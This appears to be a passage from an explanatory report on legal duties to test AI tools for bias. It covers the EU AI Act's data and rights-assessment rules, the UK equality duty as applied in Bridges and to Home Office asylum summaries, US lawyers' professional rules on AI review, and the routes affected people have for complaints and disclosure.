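A triage tool that also makes a clinical assessment may count as a medical device, so it could have eight months longer to comply than a tool that only ranks patients. The regulation also exempts systems already in use on the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. A private clinic that installs an X-ray model in July 2028 could therefore keep using it without meeting the high-risk duties. Among these exempt systems, only those intended for public authorities have a final deadline to comply.

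### Testing for bias under the AI Act

Once the high-risk duties apply, Article 10 will require developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Article 13 requires the instructions to report performance for specific groups where appropriate. Error rates for each group, measured on records like the buyer's, would help developers meet both requirements.

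If building a system involves no model training, Article 10 covers only the test data. It is unclear how this applies to a company that writes a prompt for someone else's language model, because the model was trained, but not by the company. The company should expect to need at least a test set that represents every large group in the files.

Nobody has yet specified how much testing is enough. Developers who follow official technical standards will be presumed to comply with the law, but the standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared and the others were still in development.

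Testing for bias often requires data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, which EU law restricts. A new provision lets developers and users of AI systems process such data to find and correct bias, under conditions set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. Developers and users must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, record who has access, and prevent other parties from accessing it. They must also record why they needed the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

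Audit results can help meet the first condition. The simulated psychiatric patients, for example, matched no real population, which is a good reason not to rely on synthetic records alone. Two other conditions could hinder good auditing. Keeping the data from other parties may make it hard to hire an independent auditor, and deleting it makes it harder to check next year whether the correction lasted, though an office can at least keep the totals for each group. The article permits users to test for bias but doesn't require them to.

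Public bodies, private providers of public services, and insurers that use AI to price life or health cover will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using most Annex III systems (Article 27 of the EU AI Act). The assessment must cover who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. It can reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment. A pilot large enough to compare groups would provide evidence for the assessment.

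### The UK's equality duty and the asylum tools

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, the Public Sector Equality Duty, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. In immigration work, the part on equality of opportunity doesn't apply to age, religion, nationality or ethnic origin, but the Home Office must still consider whether a tool discriminates.

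The leading case on AI is *Bridges* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty when it used live facial recognition. Nobody had proved that the software was biased. The force lost because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out. A public body can therefore breach the duty by failing to check a tool for bias, even if the tool is fair. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this didn't excuse the force.

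In March 2026, the Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, applied this reasoning to the Home Office's asylum tools. The barristers could not be satisfied that the department had met the equality duty, because it had not published its equality impact assessment. In their view, the department must find out whether the tools are more accurate for some groups than for others, and must keep monitoring them.

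The barristers also rely on general public law, which requires officials to make reasonable inquiries and consider all relevant evidence. They say the department should measure the tools' errors, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias, and whether an alternative would save as much time. If a caseworker relies on a summary that omits a relevant fact, the decision may be unlawful. They accept that this problem does not arise if the caseworker properly considers the full source material.

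The barristers' strongest practical demand is that the department should tell claimants it is using AI and show them the summary. They base this on procedural fairness and on data protection law, which gives people rights to an explanation, a copy of their data and the correction of errors. The law has an exemption for immigration control, but the barristers can't see how it would apply here.

The government says its assessments show that it complies. The opinion doesn't prove otherwise, since an unpublished assessment may be thorough, and no court has ruled on the tools. But the pilot was too small to detect even fairly large gaps between nationalities, so an assessment that relied on it would be weak evidence. Error counts for each nationality and interview language, with a record of how the department responded, would be far better evidence. The opinion also predates the national rollout,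 after which most summaries reached caseworkers unchecked, so the concern about errors is now more pressing.

UK data protection law is less of an obstacle to such counts than officials may fear. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, subject to safeguards. Sex and age are not specially protected categories of data.

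### Lawyers who use AI for review

The EU's high-risk category for justice covers tools that courts use, so it generally excludes a law firm's own review software. For law firms, professional rules matter more. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the existing duties of competence, confidentiality, communication and supervision to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits, protect client information and check the tool's output as thoroughly as the task requires.

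Under the opinion, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a smaller set of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not check every later summary by hand. This is sensible, but the test set has to resemble the rest of the documents. In the warehouse lawsuit, a test on English emails would not have revealed the missed Spanish messages.

Under Rule 26(g) of the US federal civil rules, a lawyer who signs a response to a request for documents certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. Good overall recall supports that certification, but if the lawyer knows that many of the files are in Spanish, also measuring recall on a separate Spanish sample would support it better. To protect privileged documents, lawyers can ask the court for an order under Evidence Rule 502(d), which prevents an accidental disclosure from waiving the client's protection, although the other side will still know what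 it has read.

In practice, law firms' safeguards vary. Blasi Casagran, Ballesta Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the AI legal landscape*, compared in-house tools at three firms. At the global firm, expert lawyers always reviewed the answers, and the firm told clients about the tool in its general terms. A large national firm also had experts supervise its tool but did not tell clients, reasoning that the tool only assisted and lawyers did all the final work. That reasoning is less convincing when the tool selects which documents a lawyer reads, though it may satisfy a client who cares only about the final document.

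### Who can complain, and what they can see

A US patient can complain to the health department's civil rights office, normally within 180 days, or sue under Section 1557. Courts disagree about whether private plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under that law, and since *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) they can't recover damages for emotional distress. Claims that don't require proof of discrimination may be easier. A court let the families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict continue with claims that the company had broken its insurance contracts. In discovery, plaintiffs can demand test results, prompts and logs, though companies often resist by claiming trade secrecy. Before suing, a member of an employer's health plan can request free copies of the documents relevant to a denial, including any internal guideline the plan relied on.

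In the UK, a claimant can ask a court to review whether a public body has complied with the equality duty, but must usually do so within three months. The claimant can also request their personal data and complain to the data protection regulator. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports the Open Rights Group's view that the March opinion makes it possible for asylum applicants to bring challenges. Applicants are unlikely to do so if they don't know that a model summarised their interview.

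People in the EU can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems. Once the high-risk duties apply, a person significantly affected by a decision based on an Annex III system can generally ask for an explanation of the system's role. Data protection law already gives some protection against human review that is only a formality. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score.

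These rights mostly give people access to their own records, but proving a difference between groups also requires other people's records. In British and EU discrimination cases, a claimant who proves facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the office, but proving those facts may require statistics. Under the 2026 amendments, equality bodies in the European Union can obtain AI Act documents through the supervising authority, which must request them from the developer or user where necessary. The hotel cleaner has no such power. She can ask Social Security for her claim file and might find that the summary left out her scan, but she can't see whether summaries usually include the scans of men with the same injury.
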